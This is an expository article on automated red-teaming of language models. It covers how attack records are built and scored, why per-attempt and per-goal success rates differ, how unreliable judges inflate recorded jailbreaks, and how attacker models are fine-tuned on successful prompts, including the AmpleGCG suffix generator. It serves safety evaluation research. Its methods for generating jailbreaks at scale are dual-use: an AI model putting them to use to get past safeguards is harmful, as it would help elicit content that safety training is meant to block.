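# Training on past red-teaming results to find prompts that jailbreak language models

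## Red teaming, jailbreaks and the record of past attempts

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to learn how it fails, on behalf of people who want it to be safe. The name comes from American military exercises of the early 1960s, in which a "red" team played the Soviet side. The practice reached AI through computer security. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it broadly as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

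Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its safety training or filters should prevent. The target model is the model under test plus any filters around it. The definition includes the filters because a prompt that works on the model alone may still fail against the product customers use.

Developers have several reasons to commission attacks on their own models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes what OpenAI gains from outside testers. Some testers find new risks. People testing the speech features of GPT-4o found that the model would sometimes imitate the user's own voice without being asked. Others find holes in existing safeguards. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found a category of visual synonyms that got sexual content past its defences, which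 OpenAI strengthened before release. Outside experts also bring knowledge of law, medicine or regional politics that a company may lack, and their independence makes the results easier to trust.

People first did this work by hand and still do some of it that way, but they are slow and the number of possible prompts is enormous. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another, and much of the work has since been automated. OpenAI also combines the two methods by having people write a first set of prompts and a model generate more from them.

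### One round of the loop

An automated red team repeats a cycle. The tester picks a goal, which is an output the target model should refuse. An attacker model, which is also a language model, writes a prompt to elicit that output. The target model responds, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether the response is unsafe. A program then stores the attempt.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write the cycle down compactly. With q for the goal, q′ for the prompt, r for the response and s for the verdict, it reads:

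- q′ ~ A(· | q): the attacker model draws a prompt, given the goal
- r ~ V(· | q′): the target model draws a response, given the prompt
- s = J(q, r), which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise

The judge compares the response with the original goal, q, rather than with q′, because an attacker often disguises the goal and a target model may give a harmless answer to the disguised version. The symbol "~" means "drawn at random from". Language models usually choose each word at random, favoring more probable words, so the same goal, or even the same prompt, can fail on one try and succeed on the next.

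The attempts stored over many rounds form an attack record, and each entry contains a goal, a prompt, a response and a verdict. One entry might show that a prompt from family A failed on goal 17, and the next that a prompt from family B succeeded on it. Human red teams keep more detailed notes. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI asks its testers for the prompt and response, the category of the finding, a risk level and the reasoning behind that level. Every kind of judge makes mistakes, so the record includes some wrong verdicts.

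*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 120 papers on red teaming, describes this cycle as a search. It breaks any automated attack method into a state space, a search goal and a search operation. The state space is the set of things the method can try, which may be whole prompts or only short suffixes attached to a prompt. The search goal is the test for success. A direct goal is for a judge to rate the response "unsafe". Some methods instead use a proxy that is faster to check, such as whether the response begins in an agreeable way, but the proxy doesn't always match real success. The search operation is how the method gets from one candidate to the next. A language model may rewrite the last prompt, a genetic algorithm may combine two prompts, or reinforcement learning may adjust the attacker model.

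This framing shows where records of past attacks can enter the search. A method that ignores its past results can only keep sampling. Lin and colleagues found two kinds of method in which earlier results shape the search operation. Some put successful prompts back into a library of templates for later use, and in others the attacker model reads past attempts before it writes the next one. Lin and colleagues also found that automated methods search the space systematically and at scale but often produce similar attacks, whereas people working by hand come up with more varied ideas but cannot cover the space.

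### Counting successes

Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate. The term refers to at least two quantities, and confusing these has made many comparisons unreliable.

The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. If 10,000 attempts yield 200 jailbreaks, the rate is 2%. The per-goal rate within k attempts is the share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A goal counts the same whether one attempt succeeds or all k do.

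A simple formula connects the two when every attempt on a goal is independent and has the same chance p of success. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, since independent probabilities multiply. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02 and the attacker makes k = 150 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^150, or about 0.048, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. A report of 2% per attempt and a report of 95% over 150 attempts can therefore both be correct for the same attacker, target and prompts.

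Two methods may be equally effective even if one reports a 2% success rate per attempt and the other reports 95% per goal. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, while the per-goal rate is the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeds, so allowing more tries can raise it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing the two rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

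Chouldechova and colleagues found the error in published work. Huang and colleagues had reported in 2023 that their method, which varies the settings the target model uses to sample words, succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for a well-known gradient-based attack. But their method was given 392 responses per goal, and the gradient-based attack only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B with no attack, sending it 160 plain requests 50 times each with its sampling set to be highly random. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were barely harmful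 (the earlier study had counted 31% as successes on a single plain try), so the 83% is weak evidence of how safe Llama 2 was. It does show that a success rate over many tries should be compared with the rate from repeating the plain request as many times.

Which of two methods does better can even depend on k. Feng and colleagues compared random text alterations with ADV-LLM, using GPT-4.1-mini as the target. The random alterations did worse on a single attempt but better by the fifteenth. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger swing on Vicuna, an older model. Under the original settings, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt led a fixed fictional template by 32 percentage points. It trailed by 50 points when each was limited to five responses per goal. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack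 could run, and the study used only 50 goals. The swing is therefore not a clean measure of the effect of k, but it is a reason not to rank attacks that had unequal budgets.

The formula itself needs some care, because real goals differ in difficulty. Suppose the average chance is still 2%, but half of the goals have a 4% chance and the other half cannot be reached at all. The per-attempt rate is unchanged. The per-goal rate levels off near one half:

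| Attempts per goal (k) | Every goal at 2% | Half at 4%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |

Putting the average p into the formula thus gives an upper limit for independent attempts, and the true figure is lower, sometimes much lower, when some goals are harder than others. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an AI agent carry out malicious instructions hidden in the data it was reading. The agent was built on a Claude model from October 2024. Across five such tasks, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every task had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain, so some of the tasks must have been much harder than the average suggests.

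Feng and colleagues account for this variation by assuming that the chances of success for different goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. They fit the curve to a modest number of attempts per goal. With 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within 2 percentage points on average, while a simpler baseline was off by about 12. The growth in the success rate at large k depends mostly on goals with very small chances of success, which a single-attempt test is least likely to detect.

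The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't when the attacker learns from its record. If the attacker model reads attempt 30 before it writes attempt 31, the second depends on the first, and the chance of success should change as the run goes on. The formula still serves as a baseline. If a learning attacker does no better than the curve for independent attempts at the same k, the learning hasn't helped.

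Some papers use the same label for another quantity. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal only if all k attempts succeed, so its rate measures how reliably an attack works and falls as k grows. A prompt that works 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of succeeding in all of ten attempts, although it would almost always succeed at least once. A success rate is therefore very hard to interpret without k and the counting rule.

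### Measuring variety

A red team can reach a high success rate by repeating one jailbreak, so researchers also report diversity, meaning how much the successful prompts differ from one another. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) measures diversity separately from quality, which it defines as the share of prompts that draw a toxic response. Diversity alone would be a worthless target, since random text is very diverse.

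One common measure starts from embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, which works as a position in space. Training places texts with similar meanings near each other, so two phrasings of one question land close together and a question about tax law lands far from a question about sourdough. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their positions. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Averaging this distance over every pair in a set gives the mean pairwise distance:

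D = average over all pairs i < j of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

where eᵢ is the embedding of prompt i.

Embeddings depend heavily on subject matter, so if an attacker applies the single trick of family A to fifty unrelated goals, the fifty prompts lie far apart and D is high, even though one fix might stop them all. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes more generally that spread in embedding space does not guarantee variety in attack style or in the kind of harm. Because D is an average, it also hides clumping. A hundred prompts made up of two texts at distance 1 from each other, each repeated fifty times, score about 0.5, the same as a hundred different prompts that all lie 0.5 apart.

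The alternative is to count categories. A team lists attack styles and harms, sorts each successful prompt into a cell of the resulting grid, and reports its coverage, which is the share of cells it has filled. Quality-diversity search, a family of methods, puts this measure into practice by trying to fill every cell with a strong example. Coverage would reveal the repetition in family A, provided that the grid separates prompts by attack style. It would not reveal a new kind of jailbreak, which is what a red team most wants to find, because the prompt would be sorted into the wrong cell or into "other". Coverage also ignores variety within a cell, where one prompt counts as much as five hundred.

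Older work often measures word overlap instead. Self-BLEU scores each text by how many short runs of words it shares with the rest of the set, and a lower score means more variety. Self-BLEU only compares sets fairly when they are the same size, but methods find different numbers of successful prompts. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) therefore draws many equal-sized samples from each set and averages their scores. The same precaution makes sense for category counts, because a larger set covers more categories by chance.

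### Training on the record, or searching on

Supervised fine-tuning is one of two common methods in work on attacker models. It takes a model that has already learned language in general and trains it further to reproduce chosen examples. The training adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of an example slightly more probable given the words before it. To make an attacker this way, a team selects the successful prompts from its record and trains the model to write similar prompts when given a goal.

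In reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes its own prompts instead of copying examples, and the verdict on whether each prompt worked becomes the reward. Training then makes rewarded prompts more probable and unrewarded ones less probable. The attacker can discover prompts that no record contains, but only if some of its attempts succeed. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the attacker would need about 10,000 attempts on average to get its first reward.

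Suppose a team has recorded 10,000 attempts, of which 200 succeeded, and 150 of those successes belong to family A. If the team fine-tuned the attacker on the successes, three quarters of the training examples would come from family A. The attacker's success rate would probably rise, since family A evidently works on this target, but many of the prompts it then produced would also belong to family A.

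Open-ended search does not update the attacker's parameters. It takes a recent successful prompt, asks for a variation, and keeps the result if it succeeds and differs from those already kept. Older attempts serve as starting points, but no model is trained to find patterns in them. The search can move away from family A, but it will waste many attempts on ideas that a trained attacker would avoid.

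So the team has to decide whether to train on the results of its earlier attempts or keep searching from its latest finds. The choice may well depend on why it is red teaming. A developer who has just repaired the hole behind family A wants hundreds of fresh variants to test the repair, and a trained attacker looks well suited to supply them, but those variants are of little use to a developer who fears an unknown hole. To compare the two approaches fairly, a tester would give both the same target, judge and number of attempts, counting those that went into building the record, then compare how many goals each reached and how many kinds of prompt it found.

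## What the record contains and how far its labels can be trusted

A team that trains on its attack record, or searches from it, relies on the verdicts stored there. A well-documented example is the set of 38,961 attacks that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Each entry holds the full conversation, the size and type of the target model, an anonymous number for the attacker, and the attacker's short description of the plan, which serves as the goal. Its two verdicts are the attacker's own rating of success, from 0 to 4, and a harmfulness score from an automated model. Reviewers also added topic tags to a random 1,000 of the conversations.

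Anyone who wants to reuse such entries later would also need the target's exact version, filters and sampling settings, and the judge's instructions and cutoff. Without these, it's hard to know what a stored "success" meant.

### Where the attempts come from

Anthropic's attackers were 324 paid crowdworkers in the United States. They rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. That figure isn't comparable with the per-attempt success rates of automated attacks, because a worker could continue an attack for several turns and saw two responses at each turn.

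Public competitions can collect far more. HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, gathered about 600,000 prompts, according to Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) in *Guarding the Guardrails*. Their own challenge was much smaller but has careful labels. Forty-eight students at Sapienza University of Rome had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers sorted the conversations by hand into seven families of attack and added two categories for cases outside the scheme:

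| Attack family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made triggers from automated attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Data poisoning (of the conversation, not of training data) | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
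| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The rows add up to more than 1,364 because most conversations combined several techniques. I would not read much into the order of the families, because twelve successes in 51 tries are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and one of the nine had a success rate of 48%, so a family that students happened to use on that task would look stronger than it is.

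Ordinary users are another source. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) mined two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for jailbreaks that people had written without being asked to. The researchers took conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, sent the users' prompts to a model with only light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful response. They identified 35 tactics by reading about 200 of these prompts, then used GPT-4 to look for those tactics and new ones in the rest. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters of similar tactics.

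WildTeaming, the attack method built on this collection, picks several tactics at random and has a language model apply them together to a plain request. Two filters remove results that are off topic or have lost their harmful intent. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the method succeeded on 80% of goals, about the same as PAIR, an older method in which an attacker model repeatedly revises its prompt. WildTeaming was better at finding several different successes for the same goal. Averaged over targets of one to five distinct successes in 30 tries, its success rate was 60%, compared with 45% for PAIR.

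The researchers also used WildTeaming to generate WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts and responses. The tactics came from real users, but the prompts are synthetic. About 83,000 are disguised harmful requests, and the rest are plain harmful requests and harmless requests, both plain and disguised. The harmful prompts are paired with model-written refusals because the dataset is meant to train models to refuse. A team could therefore use the prompts as candidates, but would still have to run them against its own target model to learn which ones work.

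Logs of earlier automated runs are the easiest source to obtain, and they can be very large. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) includes an attack called Best-of-N, which randomly changes the characters of a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times per goal. But larger logs aren't necessarily more varied. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, prompts from three automated methods contained about four to five tactics each, while the users' prompts averaged just over six.

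### How a response gets its verdict

The crudest automated judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every other response as a success. A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A language-model judge is given written instructions, sometimes with a detailed rubric, and either answers yes or no or gives a score. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 39 used classifiers, 35 used language-model judges, 14 used refusal phrases and 13 used human labels. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

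These judges apply different standards. If a target model answers a request for dangerous instructions with ones that wouldn't work, the human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could still count the response as harmful, because they were assessing whether the model had tried to comply. Wan and colleagues used the same standard for requests about weapons or hacking, but for fake news they required a response that could plausibly do harm. Under that rule, an absurd and obviously joking news story counted as a failed attack, but a judge that looks only for refusals would label it a success.

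A graded score keeps more information than a yes-or-no label, but counting successes then requires a cutoff. Wan and colleagues had a language model score the same responses from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did.

Human labels are the usual standard for checking the other judges, yet people disagree too. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

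κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks, kappa among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on the five-point scale. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55. Agreement was modest, but the researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Clear written rules seem to help. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models assist with research misconduct, three people labelled 1,000 responses under a shared rubric and reached a kappa of 0.88.

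A team can also build a judge for its particular target. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* to find false statements by an early GPT-3 model. They sampled the model's ordinary output, grouped similar sentences, and drew from every group to get a varied subset. People then labelled 20,000 statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers had added "neither" after seeing how many of the model's statements were opinions or too obscure to judge. Finally, they trained a classifier on the labels and used its score as the reward for an attacker model.

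For comparison, the researchers trained a second classifier on an existing dataset of true and false claims, which had no "neither" category. The attacker soon learned to exploit this classifier, which marked 95% of the resulting outputs as false even though they tended to be toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. With the tailored classifier, the attacker elicited political statements that resembled misinformation, and the classifier marked 74% of the outputs as false, compared with 30% of ordinary outputs.

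This is good evidence that an attacker will find the gaps in a judge trained on somebody else's data, but weaker evidence that the tailored judge was accurate. The 74% comes from the tailored judge itself, which recognised only 44% of the held-out statements that people had labelled false. The two human labellers agreed on just 60.5% of statements. Still, the extra category removed one easy way to fool the judge, and the team only knew to add it because they had read the target's output.

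### Why rare successes attract wrong verdicts

Even a fairly accurate judge can fill a record with false successes when true ones are rare. Take 1,000 attempts, of which 2% really succeed. The judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures:

- Of the 20 true successes, it records 18 and misses 2.
- Of the 980 failures, it records 49 as successes.

The record now shows 67 successes, of which 49 (about 73%) are mislabeled. Only 2 of the 933 recorded failures are mislabeled. The judge was therefore right on 949 of the 1,000 responses, so a report of "95% accuracy" would be correct but would hide the fact that most of the recorded successes are wrong.

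In general, if π is the true success rate, s the share of successes the judge catches and f the share of failures it wrongly flags, then

share of recorded successes that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

With the same judge, the share of wrong successes falls quickly as true success becomes more common:

| True success rate | Real successes recorded per 1,000 | False successes recorded per 1,000 | Share wrong |
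|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |

So the problem is worst for well-defended targets, where successes are rare and most valuable. If a team fine-tuned an attacker on the 67 prompts in the example, nearly three quarters of its training examples would be failed prompts.

A team that knows s and f can correct the overall success rate. The recorded rate is 6.7%, and (0.067 − f) / (s − f) gives the true rate of 2%. But a small error in f can make the estimate quite wrong. If the team believed f was 4% when it was really 5%, it would estimate 3.1%. The team also can't use the formula to work out which of the 67 prompts to discard.

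Judge errors distort success rates per goal even more. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failures as successes and its errors are independent, 50 failed attempts on one goal have a 92% chance of producing at least one false success. Real errors are not fully independent, but an attack that makes thousands of attempts has many chances to produce a response that the judge misclassifies. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested and the lowest after correcting for false successes.

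### Measured error rates

Wan and colleagues provide a real case close to the example above. They ran a gradient-based attack on two older Llama models and had one person label all 1,040 responses. Only 48, or 4.6%, were successes. The last column below follows from their counts of errors:

| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures flagged (of 992) | Share of recorded successes that were wrong |
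|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 78% |

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, mislabeled only 2% of failed jailbreaks as successes, but almost a third of the successes it recorded were actually failures. The HarmBench classifier had the smallest share of false successes in its record but missed nearly half of the real ones. A GPT-4o judge given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer agreed most closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. These results all depend on one annotator's labels, and another person might have labeled some responses differently.

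The errors also followed patterns. OpenAI Moderation examines the response without the request, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It had no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of its 35 misses. A record labeled by this judge would therefore mark too many weapons prompts as successful and too few misinformation prompts. An attacker trained on that record would probably learn the same bias.

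*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports far less reliable labels. Of 6,642 responses that one automated judge had marked as harmful, people rated only 1,437 harmful. By those counts, 78% of the recorded successes were wrong. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also reports fewer responses towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses.

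The "coin flip" result comes from a study in which a judge had already flagged every response. The sample therefore lacked the plain refusals that make up most of a normal record and that judges handle easily. The result describes how well a second judge can tell which of the first judge's flags are correct, which is the relevant task for a team that wants to train on recorded successes.

Other recent checks were more favourable. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared its judge's verdicts with the researchers' own labels on 80 responses, using prompts on which the judge had given two similar models opposite verdicts. The labels matched the verdicts on 91% of responses, against 50% expected by chance (kappa 0.82). In *SciIntBench*, two language-model judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 verdicts, but on 92.4% when the prompts had a concealed purpose. Agreement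 between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both models can make the same mistake.

Choosing a judge also means trading one kind of error for another. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, found that a GPT judge raised far fewer false alarms than Llama Guard but agreed less with human labels overall. A judge that is accurate on one set of responses may also be less accurate on another. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes such as the style of a response could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. A team that measured its judge's errors on an earlier target should therefore measure them again on a new one.

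### Gaps and repetition in the record

Even if every label were correct, the record would be lopsided because it contains only attacks that somebody thought to try. Ganguli and colleagues tested models that had been trained on Python code, but none of the attacks asked for harmful programs. Anthropic's staff found that role-play worked against one of the models, but the released data had no examples of it. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced 80% of the attacks, so the collection reflects the habits of a small group.

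Near-duplicates distort the record further. Anthropic paid most workers for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template with a word or two changed. Each copy counts as a separate attack. If the template works, its copies can make up most of the recorded successes, and if it fails, they lower the success rate of its whole family of attacks.

Many teams also discard failed attempts. WildTeaming, for example, kept only the user prompts that had worked on its test model. The remaining successes can show how often each family of prompts worked, but not its success rate. In the Rome challenge, conflicting goals produced 74 successes and data poisoning produced 34. Judged by successes alone, conflicting goals would look more than twice as good, but it had three times as many attempts and a lower success rate.

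A verdict applies to one version of one target, so an update to the model or its filters can make the verdict out of date.

### Cleaning the record

Deduplication means grouping near-identical entries and keeping one or a few from each group. The usual method merges texts whose embeddings lie close together, which catches a lightly edited template but can miss the same trick used for unrelated goals. WildTeaming addressed this by comparing written definitions of the tactics instead of the prompts. Whatever the method, it makes sense to store how many attempts and successes each group contained, because deduplication otherwise erases the success rates.

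Repeated sampling tests whether a recorded success was a fluke. If a prompt works a third of the time, a single result is weak evidence of its success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chance of success separately for each of 100 harmful requests. As they made the target model's word choice more random, the average chance barely changed until the highest settings, but the chances varied much more from request to request.

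Resending prompts can also remove false successes. Suppose the team in the earlier example sends each of its 67 recorded successes five more times and keeps those that the judge flags at least twice. This takes 335 extra attempts. If the 18 real successes work half the time, about 14 of them will survive. If the other 49 never work and the judge's errors are independent, only about one of them will survive. But resending does little about systematic errors, because a judge that flags any mention of bombs will do so on every repeat.

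A second judge can help remove false successes if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, keeping only the responses that both judges marked as successes would leave about 16 real successes and 2 or 3 false ones. If it repeated half of the first judge's false flags, about 25 false successes would remain, and most of the list would still be wrong. Shared mistakes are common in practice. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy was 54% overall but 17% on responses that all the other judges got wrong, and for some goals almost all the judges agreed on the wrong label.

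Disagreement between judges may be more useful than agreement, because it shows which responses a person should read. In the study by Wan and colleagues, eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The 112 on which they split contained 39 of the 48 real successes. A team with a single judge can read every response the judge flagged as a success. In the worked example, reading those 67 responses would reveal all 49 false successes, but finding the two real successes the judge missed could mean reading the other 933.

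## Fine-tuning a generator on prompts that succeeded

The most direct way to use a cleaned record is to train the attacker model on the prompts that worked. The basic method is a loop:

1. Filter the record for successes, keeping each prompt together with its goal.
2. Fine-tune the attacker model to write the prompt from the goal.
3. Sample new prompts from the fine-tuned attacker, for old goals and new ones.
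4. Send the new prompts to the target model, judge the responses, and add every attempt to the record.
5. Start again from the larger record.

A generator trained on successful prompts for 300 goals can write prompts for a 301st within seconds. Resending the old prompts would not cover the new goal, because each one addresses a single goal. A method that searches for each prompt separately would have to start over.

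### The weighted loss

Fine-tuning adjusts the attacker's parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Here the loss is

L(θ) = Σᵢ −wᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | goalᵢ)

where θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ is a prompt in the record, p_θ(xᵢ | goalᵢ) is the probability that the attacker writes exactly that prompt for that goal, and wᵢ is a weight that the team chooses. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the loss is high when the attacker is unlikely to write a prompt with a large weight.

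The simplest choice is a weight of 1 for every success and 0 for every failure. Suppose the old attacker writes prompt x with probability p_old(x), and x succeeds with probability s(x). The share of x among the recorded successes is then proportional to p_old(x) × s(x). The loss is lowest when the new attacker reproduces those shares:

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × s(x) / (average success rate of the old attacker)

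Fine-tuning makes a prompt more common if it succeeds more often than average, and rarer if it succeeds less often. A prompt that the old attacker never wrote stays at a probability of zero. The equation is only approximate, because real models generalise from one prompt to similar ones, but it explains much of what follows.

Other weights correct for specific problems in the red-teaming data. If a team has sent each prompt several times, it can weight the prompt by its success rate, so a prompt that worked four times in five gets 0.8. Easy goals produce more successes than hard ones, and dividing each prompt's weight by the number of successes for its goal keeps the easy goals from dominating the training.

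A team can do the same for families of prompts. In the earlier example, 150 of 200 successes came from family A. Giving each of those a weight of 1/3 would make them count as 50 and reduce family A's share of the training from 75% to 50%. But weights that favour rare families also magnify labelling errors. If a family has a single recorded success and the team gives it as much total weight as family A, a wrong verdict on that prompt counts as much as all 150 of family A's successes.

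### The first experiments

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* introduced this approach. Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to write ordinary conversation-opening questions meant to draw offensive replies from a chatbot built on the same model. To judge the replies, they fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. This classifier labeled 84.5% of test examples correctly.

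The researchers compared four ways of generating questions.

In **zero-shot generation**, the attacker model received a one-line heading for a list of questions and continued the text. It produced half a million distinct questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The other methods used these questions and their scores as their record of past results.

In **few-shot generation**, the researchers put five questions from the record into the attacker's prompt as examples. They picked each example with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's estimated probability that the reply was offensive and T = 0.1. A question with r = 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.

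In **supervised learning**, the attacker was fine-tuned on 90% of the successful questions, weighted equally, and the rest were held back for checking. Training made only one pass over the questions, because more passes might have made the attacker's output less varied.

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that the judge scored highly. They also penalized it for diverging from the fine-tuned version, and tried three penalty strengths.

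| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Questions written by people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

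Fine-tuning more than doubled the success rate, but few-shot generation did nearly as well without training and produced more varied questions. The researchers evaluated 2,598 questions per method, so the one-point gap in success rate between the two methods is about 26 questions, which chance could easily produce. The experiment is therefore good evidence that past successes help, but it does little to show that training on them works better than including them as examples in the attacker's prompt.

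Reinforcement learning raised the success rate much further but made the questions much less varied. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked. The same judge supplied the reward and the final score, so some of the increase may come from its mistakes.

Some of the gain also came from ruder questions. The judge rated 2.3% of the zero-shot questions as offensive in themselves, compared with 9.0% after fine-tuning and 18.9% after reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty. A smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when the researchers made its few-shot sampling favour successes very strongly. Its success rate rose from 4.3% to 13.4% and its share of offensive questions rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, while Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording rather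 than tone, barely changed.

The automated questions found failures that people had missed. The researchers listed the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, and 37 of them never appeared in the human dataset.

*No Offense Taken* (2023) applied the same methods to much smaller models and showed how much the results depend on which successful prompts are used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on zero-shot successes raised the rate of offensive replies from 1.7% to 3.7%, while fine-tuning on few-shot successes raised it from 14.7% to 42.1%. Variety fell in both cases, with Self-BLEU rising from 37 to 45 and from 39 to 51, respectively.

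### Taking training examples from a search

In the basic loop, the attacker trains on its own successful prompts, so it has almost nothing to learn from if it almost never succeeds. Two methods from 2024 instead use a separate search to find training examples.

The first builds on GCG, a gradient-based search for short, meaningless strings that make a target model comply when appended to a harmful request. At each step, GCG generates a batch of candidate suffixes and scores them by how likely the target is to begin its response by agreeing. It returns the suffix with the best score and discards the rest. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) tested the discarded candidates as well and found that many of them worked, while some with excellent scores failed. The score covers the whole opening of the response, so it can be good even if the first word is still likely to be a refusal, and a target that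 has begun to refuse tends to continue.

Keeping every candidate suffix raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 20% to 77%, measured on 30 goals. For each goal where the search succeeded, it found more than 12,000 working suffixes on average, whereas GCG would have returned one.

Liao and Sun then used these suffixes as training data. They ran the search on 445 goals, kept the 318 for which it had found successes against both of their target models, and selected 200 suffixes per goal. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to produce a suffix from a goal and tested it on 100 new goals. The fairest comparison is with a version of GCG that looks for suffixes that work on many goals at once:

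| Method (target: Llama 2 7B) | Suffixes tried per goal | Goals broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, best suffix only | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG, keeping the best from each step | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99% | 7 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100% | 35 minutes |

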